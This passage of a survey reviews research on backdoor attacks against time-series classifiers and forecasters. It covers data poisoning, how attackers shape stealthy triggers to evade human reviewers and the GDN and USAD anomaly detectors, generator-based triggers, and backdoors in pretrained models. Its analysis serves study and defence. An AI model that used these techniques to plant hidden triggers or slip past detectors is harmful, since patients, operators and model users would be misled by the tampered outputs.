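# Backdoors in time-series, sensor and forecasting models

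## What a backdoor is in a model that reads signals

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model picks up during training. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, in which case it gives an output that an attacker chose. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in 2017 and have since extended them to models that read signals over time, such as heart and brain recordings, motion data from a watch, traffic counts and instrument readings from an industrial plant.

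### Signals, windows and three tasks

A time series is a sequence of readings in time order, usually at equal intervals. If several sensors record at once, the series is multivariate, with one channel per sensor. A model usually takes in a window of consecutive readings rather than the whole recording. In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested their attacks on several datasets, including ECG5000, a public set of heartbeats sorted into five classes. Each ECG5000 window has 140 readings, while an image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Jiang and colleagues argue that the smaller input leaves an attacker less room to hide anything.

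The relevant tasks are classification, forecasting and anomaly detection. A classifier assigns a label to a window of readings, such as "normal" or "abnormal" to a heartbeat. A forecaster takes a window of past readings and predicts the next ones; *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 12 past steps to predict the following 12. Forecasters need no human labels, because the readings that came after each window serve as the right answer. An anomaly detector scores how far each window departs from normal operation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An attacker would want a wrong class from the classifier, a false forecast from the forecaster and, most often, no alarm from the detector.

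### A small example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled heartbeat windows, 600 normal and 400 abnormal. An attacker who can edit the data picks 100 of the abnormal windows, adds the same faint ripple to each and changes their labels to "normal". The poisoning rate, the share of training samples that the attacker has changed, is 10%. The hospital then trains a classifier on all 1,000 windows.

Training adjusts the model's parameters until its answers match the labels, whether or not the labels are correct. The model learns from the 300 unaltered abnormal beats to label abnormal shapes "abnormal". The 100 altered beats have the same kinds of shape but the label "normal", and the ripple is the only consistent difference between the two groups. A model flexible enough to fit both groups will learn to label an abnormal beat "normal" when it contains the ripple. The hospital tests the classifier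 on fresh beats without the ripple, so its accuracy looks as it should. If the attacker later adds the ripple to a patient's abnormal beat, the classifier labels it normal.

The method comes from image recognition. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, brightened a single corner pixel in some handwritten digits, labelled those images as a different digit and trained an ordinary network on the result. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of the marked digits. They repeated the attack on a street-sign detector, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector read 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it stuck to it, and the detector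 read it as a speed-limit sign. Inside the detector they found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, so the "hidden rule" could be located in the network, at least in that case. Jiang and colleagues found that the method works much less well when copied directly to time series, and much of the later work on signals concerns better triggers.

### The training objective

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the attack as a training problem with two parts:

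$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\, \tilde{y}_j\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the stated answer. In the first sum, $x_i$ is an untouched window and $y_i$ is its true label. In the second, $\tilde{x}_j$ is a window containing the trigger and $\tilde{y}_j$ is the target label, the class the attacker wants. With the hospital's data, the first sum has 900 terms and the second has 100. Training preserves ordinary performance by making the first sum small and installs the backdoor by making the second small. For a forecaster, the true label is replaced by the readings that actually followed, and the target label by a target pattern, which is a curve the attacker chooses.

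The hospital minimises both sums without knowing it, because together they make up the loss on its training file. Lowering one sum can raise the other. Gu and colleagues found that as the share of marked images grew, the network responded to the trigger more reliably but made more errors on clean digits. An attacker who runs the training can set this balance directly. The general formula in *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) puts an adjustable weight on the backdoor term and adds a third term that penalises triggers a person or a program could detect.

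### Adversarial examples and plain poisoning

An adversarial example is a small change to an input that makes an honestly trained model err. The attacker computes it after training by searching for a weakness the model already has. Gu and colleagues compare such weaknesses to bugs in non-malicious models. A backdoor attacker instead creates the weakness and can therefore choose the trigger.

In work on signals, the boundary between backdoors and adversarial examples is less clear-cut. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, built some of their comparison triggers with the same gradient methods that produce adversarial examples. Such a trigger may shift the output of even a model trained on clean data towards the target label. A fair test would also run the triggered inputs through a clean model and attribute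 only the difference between the two models' results to the backdoor.

An attacker can also poison training data just to make a model less accurate. Flipping labels without adding a trigger teaches the model errors that show up on ordinary inputs, where a routine check on held-out data can find them. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared label flipping with backdoor poisoning on two small image datasets. The backdoors succeeded on 97 to 100% of triggered images and often left clean accuracy near its baseline. The largest loss on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, was 3.3 points, with a fifth of the training data poisoned. The affected models included a random forest and a linear classifier, so the attack is not limited to deep networks.

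### What the attacker controls

In data poisoning, the attacker changes some of the training data and the victim trains the model on it. The attacker might publish a dataset or slip records into one that somebody else is collecting. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) describes a version that favours the attacker, who may alter up to half of the data and knows the victim's model design, training algorithm and possible defences.

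Under training control, the attacker trains the model and hands it over finished. This can happen when a company outsources training or downloads a ready-made model. The attacker can then change the loss function as well, or adjust the trigger and model together. Gu and colleagues assume that the buyer tests the model on private data and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. A backdoored model passes this test because the private data contain no trigger. The buyer also has fewer remedies. Li and colleagues explain that a user who trains on somebody else's dataset can clean the data first, while a user who reaches a model only through an online interface can only filter the inputs.

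The threat model affects the results considerably. Jiang and colleagues tested one attack under two threat models, with a 10% poisoning rate in both. The success rate averaged about 99% when the attacker controlled training and 81.6% when the attacker could only poison the data.

Even 10% may be more of the training data than a real attacker could alter. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) cites a survey in which 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered between 10 and 30% of the training data, and contrasts this with practitioners' reports that outsiders could access little of theirs. Limited access does not rule out a backdoor, however. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted one in a face-recognition system by poisoning alone, and Guo and colleagues report that the attack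 succeeded more than 90% of the time with roughly one poisoned image in 10,000.

Both threat models also require access a second time, after deployment, when someone has to put the trigger into the model's input. On this step, Huang and colleagues say only that the attacker can attach triggers to samples. That takes one addition in a data file, but on a hospital ward it means altering the signal somewhere between the patient's skin and the classifier. An attacker can prepare a fixed trigger in advance, but has to compute a sample-specific trigger for each input, which requires reading and changing the window before it reaches the model. Lin and colleagues point out that in live forecasting the attacker must also choose each false reading before the time it applies to, and so can use only earlier data.

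### Poisoned labels and clean labels

The hospital example is a poisoned-label attack, because the attacker changed the labels of the altered beats. A cardiologist who looked through the 700 windows now labelled "normal" would notice the mislabelling, because one in seven shows an abnormal beat. Guo and colleagues think such attacks will probably fail if the trainer inspects the data, unless the poisoned share is very small.

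In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class. In this example, the attacker would add the ripple to 100 truly normal beats and leave their correct labels unchanged. The model is then less likely to learn the ripple, because those beats already look normal without it. Li and colleagues describe a remedy from image research, in which the attacker first blurs the genuine features of the chosen samples so that the trigger becomes easier to learn.

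How useful a clean label is to an attacker probably depends on the signal. Lin and colleagues observe that tampering is harder for people to spot in time series than in pictures or text, because reading the data takes specialist knowledge. A reviewer who would notice a false label on a picture of a stop sign might miss one on a vibration trace.

### Measuring an attack

For classifiers, researchers report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the backdoored model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target label. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 500 fresh beats, 300 normal and 200 abnormal, and the model gets 480 right, so clean accuracy is 96%. The attacker then adds the ripple to the 200 abnormal beats, and the model labels 180 of them normal, so the attack success rate is 90%.

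That calculation left out the 300 beats that were already normal. Guo and colleagues also leave out such samples, as does *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. Li and colleagues define the rate over all attacked samples and mention no exclusion, and Jiang and colleagues do not specify. A model with no backdoor might ignore the ripple, label 295 of the 300 normal beats correctly and mistake 10 of the 200 abnormal ones for normal. Its "attack success rate" would be 5% if only abnormal beats count and 61% if all 500 do. A middling rate can therefore mean a partly working backdoor or none at all, depending on the convention and on how common the target class is. This problem does not arise in one of the settings Huang and colleagues use, where each sample gets a random target label other than its true one.

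Forecasting models don't predict classes, so researchers measure error as a distance. Clean error (MAE_C) is the mean absolute difference between the forecast and the actual values on inputs without a trigger. Attack error (MAE_A) is the mean absolute difference between the forecast and the target pattern on inputs with a trigger. A low attack error usually means that the attack works. Both errors are in the units of the data, so they need a point of comparison. On one traffic dataset, Lin and colleagues found that forecasts from cleanly trained models were on average 35.6 away from the target pattern. Their attack reduced this to 17.5, while clean error rose from 17.3 to 18.2. They warn that attack error can be low even when the attack fails, if the target pattern happens to resemble the actual values.

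None of these measures reflects the size of the trigger. A success rate is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker allows to any single reading.

### Signals as sums of waves

Several attacks and defences work on the frequencies in a signal, which they obtain with the discrete Fourier transform. The transform rewrites a window of $T$ readings $x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}$ as a sum of waves by computing $X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{T-1} x_n e^{-2\pi i k n/T}$ for each whole number $k$ from 0 to $T-1$. The size of $X_k$ measures how much of the signal consists of a wave that completes $k$ cycles within the window. For example, if 100 readings trace a sine wave of height 1 through five full cycles, the transform is zero everywhere except at $k=5$ and at the mirror position $k=95$, where its size is 50 (every wave in a real-valued signal has such a mirror image).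 Adding a ripple a tenth as high with 30 cycles only slightly roughens a plot of the readings, but it produces two clear spikes of size 5 in the transform, at 30 and 70. A sudden jump in a single reading stands out in the plot but is spread evenly over all 100 frequencies in the transform. The inverse transform, $x_n = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} X_k e^{2\pi i k n/T}$, recovers the readings exactly, so an attacker can design a trigger either as a change to the readings or as a change to the frequencies.

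### Kinds of evidence

Most claims about backdoors in signal models rest on benchmark experiments, in which researchers write the trigger into data files. These experiments can show that a model learns the hidden rule and how much its accuracy on clean data falls, but not whether anyone could deliver the trigger to a working system. Tests on recorded brain, heart and motion signals include differences between people and between recording sessions, but a trigger added after recording never passes through the sensor. Only physical tests, which send the trigger through real hardware with its noise and filtering, directly test delivery. Simulations of factories and power grids can trace the effects of a wrong output, to the extent that the simulation is accurate. Defence trials measure how well a given check performs against the attacks its testers chose, and an attacker who knows the check may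 do better. Evidence on whether anyone has used such a backdoor outside a laboratory would have to come from the records of deployed systems.

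## How a trigger is kept from showing in a smooth signal

A trigger must be large enough for a model to learn but small enough to escape notice. Escaping notice is harder in a signal than in an image. A window of a signal has fewer values to alter, and those values are correlated, so an altered reading differs from the value that can be estimated from the readings on either side. People also look at signals as lines, and a changed reading bends the line, whereas a changed pixel only alters the shade of one dot.

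*TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which one value in a photograph and one reading in a heartbeat trace are both changed by 37.72%. The change is hard to see in the photograph but obvious in the trace. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares changing one point of a series to changing a whole row or column of pixels. Both papers concern adversarial examples rather than backdoors, but an altered reading looks the same on a plot in either kind of attack.

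### Two triggers with the same budget

Suppose the clean signal is a sine wave of amplitude 1 with 100 readings per cycle. Neighbouring readings differ most where the wave crosses zero, by $\sin(2\pi/100) \approx 0.063$. One attacker raises a single reading by 0.2, and another adds a half-sine bump, $0.2\sin(\pi n/50)$ for $n = 0, \dots, 50$. Both change each reading by at most 0.2, so they use the same perturbation budget.

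The spike rises by 0.2 and drops straight back, a change more than three times the largest natural step. The bump changes by at most $0.2\sin(\pi/50) \approx 0.013$ between neighbouring readings, so the altered signal moves by at most 0.076 per reading. On a plot, the spike looks like a thin vertical line, while the bump makes half a cycle slightly taller or shallower.

A program could detect even the bump in a noise-free signal, because the bump has a corner at each end. The slope of the clean sine changes by at most 0.004 from one step to the next, and each corner adds a change of 0.013. But measurement noise with a standard deviation of only 0.005 would produce slope changes about as large as those at the corners.

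### Limits on the size of the change

The simplest constraint is a cap on the largest change,

$$\max_i |g_i| \le \Delta,$$

where $g_i$ is the trigger's change at reading $i$ and $\Delta$ is the budget. In BackTime, their attack on forecasters, Lin and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 0.2 standard deviations of the training data. They allow 0.4 for the target pattern, which needs its own cap because the attacker writes it into the training data too. The sine has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the trigger cap would be 0.14. The spike and the bump would both have to shrink by about 30%, and the cap gives no reason to prefer either.

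Lin and colleagues found that the network producing their triggers kept making them larger, and that a penalty on size needed a lot of tuning. They suspect that forecasting models learn large deviations more easily. They therefore compute the trigger as $g = \Delta\tanh(\hat g)$, where $\hat g$ is the network's raw output and $\Delta$ is the budget. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the trigger cannot exceed the budget.

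A trigger can differ from the true values by more than this cap. A live attacker has only earlier data, so BackTime adds the trigger to the last clean reading before it, and the cap limits the distance from that reading. On the steepest part of the sine, the signal rises by about 0.25 over the four readings that a BackTime trigger lasts. A trigger that goes down by 0.14 over the same readings would end up about 0.39 from the true value.

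Jiang and colleagues tie the budget to the range of each sample by clipping the trigger so that

$$|g_i| \le 0.1\,(x_{\max} - x_{\min}).$$

The sine runs from −1 to 1, so the limit is 0.2 and both example triggers just pass. The limit is the same everywhere in the window. In a heartbeat signal with one tall peak, a trigger can therefore change even the nearly flat stretches by a tenth of the full range, although a change would be easiest to see there.

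### Limits on the shape of the change

A cap on size cannot separate a needle from a gentle swell, so some attacks also constrain shape. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BadTime*, an attack on longer forecasts, penalise large steps:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\sum_{i} \max\big(|\tau_{i,j} - \tau_{i-1,j}| - \varepsilon,\; 0\big)^2$$

Here $\tau_{i,j}$ is the $i$-th trigger value in channel $j$, $m$ is the total number of trigger values and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. Steps smaller than $\varepsilon$ incur no penalty, and larger ones incur a penalty equal to the square of the excess. By default BadTime overwrites readings instead of adding to them, so the $\tau$ values are the readings a reviewer would see.

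Suppose the threshold $\varepsilon$ is 0.063, the largest natural step of the sine, and the spike occurs where the sine rises through zero. The signal then jumps from −0.063 to 0.2, which exceeds the threshold by 0.2 and adds a penalty of 0.04. The bump adds no penalty over a trough and about 0.00016 at its steepest step over a crest. A suitable threshold therefore makes the penalty much larger for the spike than for the bump. However, the threshold in BadTime is 0.8. If it is in standard deviations, as the usual scaling of forecasting benchmarks suggests, it corresponds to 0.57 on the sine, and the spike adds no penalty either.

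The formula also omits the step from the trigger back to the real readings, though it includes the step into the trigger. Because it averages the reading before the trigger, $\tau_{0,j}$, over a batch of windows, a trigger that joins smoothly onto the average window can still start with a jump in a window whose readings are unusually high or low.

The second BadTime penalty applies to values outside the historical range of the channel. For each trigger value it adds

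$$\max(x_{\min} - \tau,\, 0) + \max(\tau - x_{\max},\, 0),$$

which is zero inside the range and otherwise equals the distance outside it. For the two example triggers the result depends entirely on position. At the top of the sine, the spike puts one reading above 1 and the bump puts 19 there. The spike at a zero crossing and the bump over a trough both stay in range and cost nothing. So would an overwritten reading of 1 where the true value was −1, although that is the largest change possible within the range.

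These penalties discourage a conspicuous trigger but, unlike a cap, don't rule one out. The attacker minimises them together with the attack loss, and by default Xiang and colleagues weight the smoothness penalty at 0.01, the range penalty at 2 and the attack loss at 15. The optimisation can therefore still produce a visible trigger if it steers the forecast well enough. Their triggers start from stretches of real data, though, which probably helps to keep them plausible.

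Lin and colleagues constrain shape in nearly the opposite way. Real measurements often contain fast fluctuations, so they want the trigger to fluctuate too, and they penalise the absolute value of its sum over time:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = \text{average over triggered channels of } \Big|\sum_i g_i\Big|$$

This sum is zero only if the trigger's rises and falls cancel. It is 0.2 for the spike and about 6.4 for the bump, so the loss penalizes the bump about 32 times as much. A zero sum does not guarantee noise-like behaviour, since one slow swing up and then down also cancels. BackTime's triggers have only four readings, which leaves little room for a slow swing, so the loss probably works better there than it would for long triggers.

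### Matching the spectrum

An attacker may also try to keep the signal's frequency spectrum looking normal. The Fourier transform is linear, so adding a trigger with transform $G_k$ changes the clean signal's transform from $X_k$ to $X_k + G_k$. The spectrum changes little if, at every frequency $k$, $|G_k|$ is small compared with the usual size of the signal and its noise.

In a window of one cycle, the clean sine's transform has magnitude 50 at $k=1$ and its mirror position, and zero elsewhere. The bump adds 6.4 at $k=0$ (a shift in the average), 5 at $k=1$, 2.1 at $k=2$, and less than 0.2 from $k=5$ up to the middle of the spectrum. The spike adds exactly 0.2 at every frequency. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 also adds about 0.2 at each frequency, so the spike would be hard to distinguish from noise in the spectrum, even though it is ten standard deviations high in a plot of the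 signal. A normal-looking spectrum is therefore weak evidence that a trigger is hard to see in the signal itself. Jiang and colleagues show the signal and the spectrum for a heartbeat and an earthquake recording, and describe the clean and triggered versions as imperceptibly different in each.

Gu, Zhong and colleagues argue that slow changes are easier to see than fast ones, because people notice a shift in level but take rapid oscillation for noise. Their attack, SFAttack, rewrites the perturbation as a sum of cosines, deletes the lowest quarter of the frequencies, and scales up the rest to restore the perturbation's original overall size. This filter would remove nearly all of the bump and keep most of the spike.

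That advice conflicts with a smoothness penalty and with the view of Jiang and colleagues that smooth triggers look more natural. The disagreement may come partly from the slow perturbations that Gu, Zhong and colleagues criticise, which resemble square waves. The sudden edges of such waves are rich in high frequencies, and a viewer may be noticing those edges. How noticeable a trigger is also depends on the clean signal. Oscillation is easy to hide in a jittery traffic count but hard to hide in a slowly changing temperature, where a gentle drift would attract less attention.

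### Distances and human inspectors

Most papers report stealth as the distance between the clean and altered signals. Jiang and colleagues use the trigger's root mean square (the square root of its average squared value), which averaged 2.1% of the signal's range across 13 datasets, well below the 10% limit. Over one full cycle, it is 1% of the range for the spike and 5% for the bump, so by this measure the spike is stealthier than both the bump and the average trigger in their experiments.

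SFAttack also scores well on distance measures. It concentrates its changes on the shapelet, the stretch of a series that best separates the classes, and changes the rest only slightly. In these tests the shapelet was set to half the length of the window, so the changes were only loosely local. On heartbeat data with one common classifier, the perturbation had an overall size of 10.3, against 13.3 to 15.8 for six other attacks with broadly similar success rates. Its low-frequency content was 2.3, against 4.1 to 5.5, but this is almost guaranteed because the method deletes low frequencies. Gu, Zhong and colleagues treat these distances as measures of what people can see, without testing this on viewers.

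Wang and colleagues argue that the smallest change is not always the best hidden one, because a slightly altered sample may drift away from its own class. They propose a "Camouflage Coefficient":

$$C = \frac{\|x^* - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x^* - m_j\| / d_j}$$

Here $x^*$ is the altered sample, $m_i$ is the average of its true class and $m_j$ is the average of the class the model wrongly assigns. Dividing by $d_i$ and $d_j$, the typical distance of each class's members from their average, corrects for the spread of the classes. A value below 1 means the sample is still relatively closer to its true class. An abnormal heartbeat with a low coefficient still looks abnormal even though the model labels it normal. Wang and colleagues ran two human studies to check that the coefficient reflects what people perceive. But the coefficient measures resemblance to a class, not signs of tampering, so a trace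 that clearly looks abnormal can score low and still have an odd notch in it.

Evidence from trained inspectors is limited and indirect. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three board-certified cardiologists sorted 50 heart recordings into real and model-generated ones. They were right 52%, 44% and 44% of the time. Someone guessing at random would score between about 36% and 64% in most such tests, so these scores are consistent with guessing, though 50 recordings are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. None of the recordings contained a trigger, but the test suggests that a generative model can produce a heart trace that experts accept as real. This is some evidence that generated triggers could escape notice, but it doesn't address fixed triggers.

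Jiang and colleagues claim that human inspectors cannot detect their poisoned samples, citing the root mean square and their own plots as evidence. In those plots, a fixed trigger leaves a conspicuous block at the start of the signal and repeated power-line noise gives the signal a sawtooth edge, while their generated trigger follows the curve. One figure overlays the clean signal on the altered one, which makes differences easier to see than they would be for a reviewer with only the altered file. None of these works tested whether reviewers could pick triggered windows out of a dataset, so it is unknown how often a specialist would catch one.

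### Anomaly detectors

Lin and colleagues considered human judgement unreliable for this kind of data, so they used two anomaly detectors, GDN and USAD. GDN learns how channels depend on one another and flags readings that break the pattern. USAD learns to reconstruct normal data and flags what it reconstructs badly. The researchers trained both detectors on clean data and then ran them on the poisoned training set, which contained triggers and target patterns.

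The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned segment a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. USAD scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on the five datasets. GDN scored between 0.53 and 0.55 on four of them and 0.645 on Weather, a set of meteorological readings. At its alarm threshold, USAD flagged almost none of the poisoned segments on four of the datasets.

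The test did not include a larger, obvious change, so it doesn't show whether the detectors could find anything in these data. Both detectors score how unusual a segment is. A reviewer could instead search for a trigger and target pattern that repeatedly occur together, even if each looks ordinary alone.

Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with the same two detectors and added a control, a shift of three standard deviations. AUCs for the control ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, so the detectors work, though on some datasets they barely detected even this shift. BackTime was easier to detect than in the original test, with average AUCs between 0.60 and 0.80 on three sets of electricity-transformer readings. Both papers used one of those sets, ETTm1, on which GDN's AUC rose from 0.54 in the original test to 0.64, and USAD's from 0.53 to 0.63. AUCs for BadTime's own triggers were between 0.44 and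 0.63.

The comparison somewhat favours BadTime. Its attacker controls the training, so the victim never sees the poisoned data, and Xiang and colleagues therefore ran the detectors only on BadTime's triggered inputs. For BackTime they ran them on whole poisoned series, where the target patterns may have contributed to the higher scores.

Even where detectors scored highest, they would be of little use as alarms. On ETTh2, where GDN reached an average AUC of 0.80 against BackTime, a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of clean data caught only about 6% of the poisoned data. The detector ranked poisoned data above clean data fairly often, but rarely placed it among the most suspicious few per cent, which is all an operator would have time to check.

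## Benchmark tests on classifiers: triggers shaped in the waveform

Researchers usually use public archives of labelled windows, such as the UCR archive of single-channel series, to test whether a classifier will learn a given trigger. Xiang and colleagues list seven backdoor attacks on time-series classifiers. The earliest triggers were patches borrowed from image attacks, while later algorithms shape a trigger for each window.

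### Patches copied from images

A short run of extreme readings is the nearest time-series equivalent of BadNets' bright corner pixel. Jiang and colleagues replaced 5% of each window (7 of the 140 readings in an ECG5000 heartbeat) with alternating copies of its maximum and minimum. In one version they always put this patch at the start of the window, and in another they put it over peaks or troughs. For a third trigger, they added a faint repeating wave across the whole window to imitate the power-line noise common in heart recordings.

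Jiang and colleagues tried these triggers on 13 datasets with three kinds of network: TCN and ResNet, which slide small filters along the signal, and LSTM, which reads it one step at a time. In each of the 39 combinations, they poisoned 10% of the training samples and made the first class the target label. The two patches succeeded on an average of 52% and 54% of triggered windows, and the power-line noise on 74%. They suspect that natural peaks and troughs mask the sudden jumps in a patch.

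For some of these datasets, even 52% may overstate what the model learned. Eight of the 13 have only two classes. If the count included windows already in the target class, a model with no backdoor would score about 50% on a balanced two-class set. The patch at the start averaged 54% on those eight. On ArabicDigits, which has ten classes of spoken digits, it scored 52 to 57%, far above the 10% expected by chance. The networks therefore learned the patch to some extent on that dataset.

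Huang and colleagues tested a different patch, which replaced 15 readings with random noise. Each target label had its own patch, and half of the training data contained triggers. Average success ranged from 45% on UWave, a set of hand gestures, to 86% on ElectricDevices, a set of household power readings. Success also varied widely between networks. On UWave, the patch succeeded 98.9% of the time against a plain convolutional network and 15.9% of the time against an LSTM. It also lowered the five networks' clean accuracy on UWave by an average of 18 points. A patch can therefore be a reliable trigger, but an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network cannot count on it.

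### Searching for a trigger

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification*, searched for a trigger instead of using a hand-made patch. Their method, TimeTrojan, looks for a trigger that meets several goals at once within set constraints, so that the model strongly links the trigger to the target label. They tested it on six types of classifier and six real-world datasets, and report that in most cases the attack succeeded 100% of the time without affecting accuracy on clean data.

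Huang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on TimeTrojan, later re-tested a version of the attack that uses a genetic algorithm, which randomly alters and recombines candidate triggers and keeps the ones that work best. In a harder test with random target labels, its average success rate was 100% on greenhouse-gas readings, 95.7% on smartwatch recordings of racket sports and 89.5% on Epilepsy, a set of accelerometer recordings. The results gave less support to the claim about clean accuracy, since the convolutional network's accuracy on the racket-sports data fell from 82.0% to 52.5%.

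The search is also slow. Generating triggers for the 352 training windows of UWave took 34 hours, or nearly six minutes per window. An attacker could accept this delay while preparing poisoned data, but usually not after deployment, when each new window needs its own trigger.

### Training a generator and a classifier in turn

Huang and colleagues timed TSBA, Jiang and colleagues' attack, at 28 seconds for the same UWave windows. TSBA gets its triggers from a generator, a small neural network that takes a window and returns a change to add to it. Once trained, the generator can produce a trigger for a new window without another search.

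Training starts with the classifier alone, which makes 20 passes through the clean data. The attacker then picks 10% of the training windows at random, and the two networks take turns. In the generator's turn, the classifier stays fixed while the generator adjusts its triggers to push the classifier towards the target label. A clip keeps each reading's change within 10% of the window's range. The attacker then adds freshly triggered copies of the chosen windows to the training set, all with the target label. In the classifier's turn, the generator stays fixed and the classifier trains on the enlarged set. In symbols, the two turns are

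$$g \leftarrow \arg\min_g \sum_{x \in D_p} L\big(f(x+g(x)),\, y_t\big),$$

$$f \leftarrow \arg\min_f \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \sum_{x \in D_p} L\big(f(x+g(x)),\, y_t\big),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $g(x)$ is the clipped trigger for window $x$, $D$ is the clean training set, $D_p$ is the chosen tenth and $y_t$ is the target label. The second line is the backdoor objective from the hospital example, except that the triggers change from round to round. The cycle runs for up to 500 passes.

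The generator finds changes that the classifier already responds to slightly, and training the classifier then strengthens that response. Jiang and colleagues adopted this design because the models had trouble learning simple triggers. They call the generator a generative adversarial network, but the training steps include no second network to judge whether a triggered window looks real, so only the clip limits the trigger.

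Some of these triggers may fool even a clean model, as adversarial examples do. Jiang and colleagues do not report how the triggers affect a clean model, so it is uncertain how much of the effect comes from the backdoor.

### TSBA's results under the two threat models

When the attacker controls the training, the victim receives the classifier trained alongside the generator. Here TSBA succeeded on every triggered window in 19 of the 39 combinations and on an average of 98.2% in the other 20. In the data-poisoning setting, the attacker uses the finished generator to alter 10% of the training samples, and the victim trains a new classifier on the result. The success rate then averaged 81.6% and ranged from 69.4% to 94.0%.

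The table gives averages over the 39 combinations that Jiang and colleagues tested. The last row is for a "universal" generator, which they trained on other datasets.

| Trigger | Who trains the final classifier | Average success | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at the start | Attacker | 52% | 6.0 points |
| Patch over peaks or troughs | Attacker | 54% | 8.5 points |
| Power-line noise | Attacker | 74% | 5.4 points |
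| TSBA generator | Attacker | 99% | 2.4 points |
| TSBA generator | Victim | 82% | 4.9 points |
| Universal generator | Victim | 80% | About 3 points |

Part of the gap between 99% and 82% probably arises because the generator fitted its triggers to one particular classifier. The victim's new classifier starts from different random weights and may respond to other features. When the attacker controls training, the classifier trains on each chosen window both with and without the trigger. Data poisoning leaves out the clean versions, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why it lowers clean accuracy more.

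The 82% figure may be somewhat too high. Jiang and colleagues stopped training when clean accuracy and attack success on validation data were at their best. A real victim could not do this, because they wouldn't know there was a trigger to test. The uncertainty about target-class windows also affects the figure. On the eight two-class datasets, success under data poisoning averaged 82%. If half of the counted windows already belonged to the target class, the trigger may have changed the answer on only about 64% of the rest.

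TSBA's triggers had a root mean square of about 2% of the signal's range on average, a fifth of that of the power-line noise. On the single-channel earthquake recordings it was 0.8%. The changes were uneven, and in seven of the single-channel datasets, those to the most heavily altered 1% of readings had a root mean square of 4 to 7% of the range. Jiang and colleagues measured these triggers with a fourth network, in a setting where the attacker controlled training, so the results do not show how large a trigger has to be when the attacker can only poison data.

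To train the universal generator, they combined ten other single-channel datasets and drew a new random sample and target class in each round. They then used it to poison the original 13 datasets without further tuning. Its success rate ranged from 68.6 to 92.0% and averaged about 80%; the 70% given in their introduction is close to the worst result. Knowing the victim's dataset in advance therefore added less than two points to the success of data poisoning, while controlling the training added about 17. The attacker still has to get the altered samples into the victim's training set.

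In their own comparison, Huang and colleagues confirmed that TSBA is strong with a single target label, where it averaged 90% or more, but found it weak with random target labels.

### Altering a model that somebody else trained

An attacker may be able to alter a finished model without having the training data or controlling the training. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of this case. In transfer learning, a user downloads a "teacher" model, freezes some of its layers and retrains the others on a smaller dataset to get a "student". A backdoor in the frozen layers can pass to the student.

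In their attack, which later authors call BackTransfer, the attacker first chooses neurons in the teacher that are active enough to survive pruning, a defence that deletes idle neurons, but change little when somebody retrains the model on clean data. The attacker then adjusts a short segment of signal until it strongly activates those neurons, while limiting the error when an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal inputs, reconstructs the triggered signal. Since the attacker has no training data, they construct an artificial input for each class by starting from an average of public recordings and changing it until the teacher assigns it to that class with high confidence. Retraining some of the teacher's weights on these inputs, with and without the trigger, installs the backdoor.

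Wang and colleagues tested the method on images and on heartbeats from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database. For time series, they report 97.2% classification accuracy on clean inputs and a 27.1 to 56.1% improvement in attack success over a weaker attack when the victim pruned or retrained the model. The improvement doesn't measure how often the trigger worked. Jiang and colleagues point out that the method turned the signals into images and then used image attacks.

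Work on pretrained time-series classifiers is still sparse. *Mind the Intention* (2026), a paper on attacking forecasts for electricity distribution networks, still uses BackTransfer as its example of an attack on such models, then discusses the more recent work on forecasting.

### TrojanTime

*TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can change a trained classifier's weights but knows nothing about its training data. Simply retraining the model on an unrelated dataset would work badly, because the model might put nearly all of that dataset's windows in one or two classes, leaving the attacker no examples with which to preserve the others.

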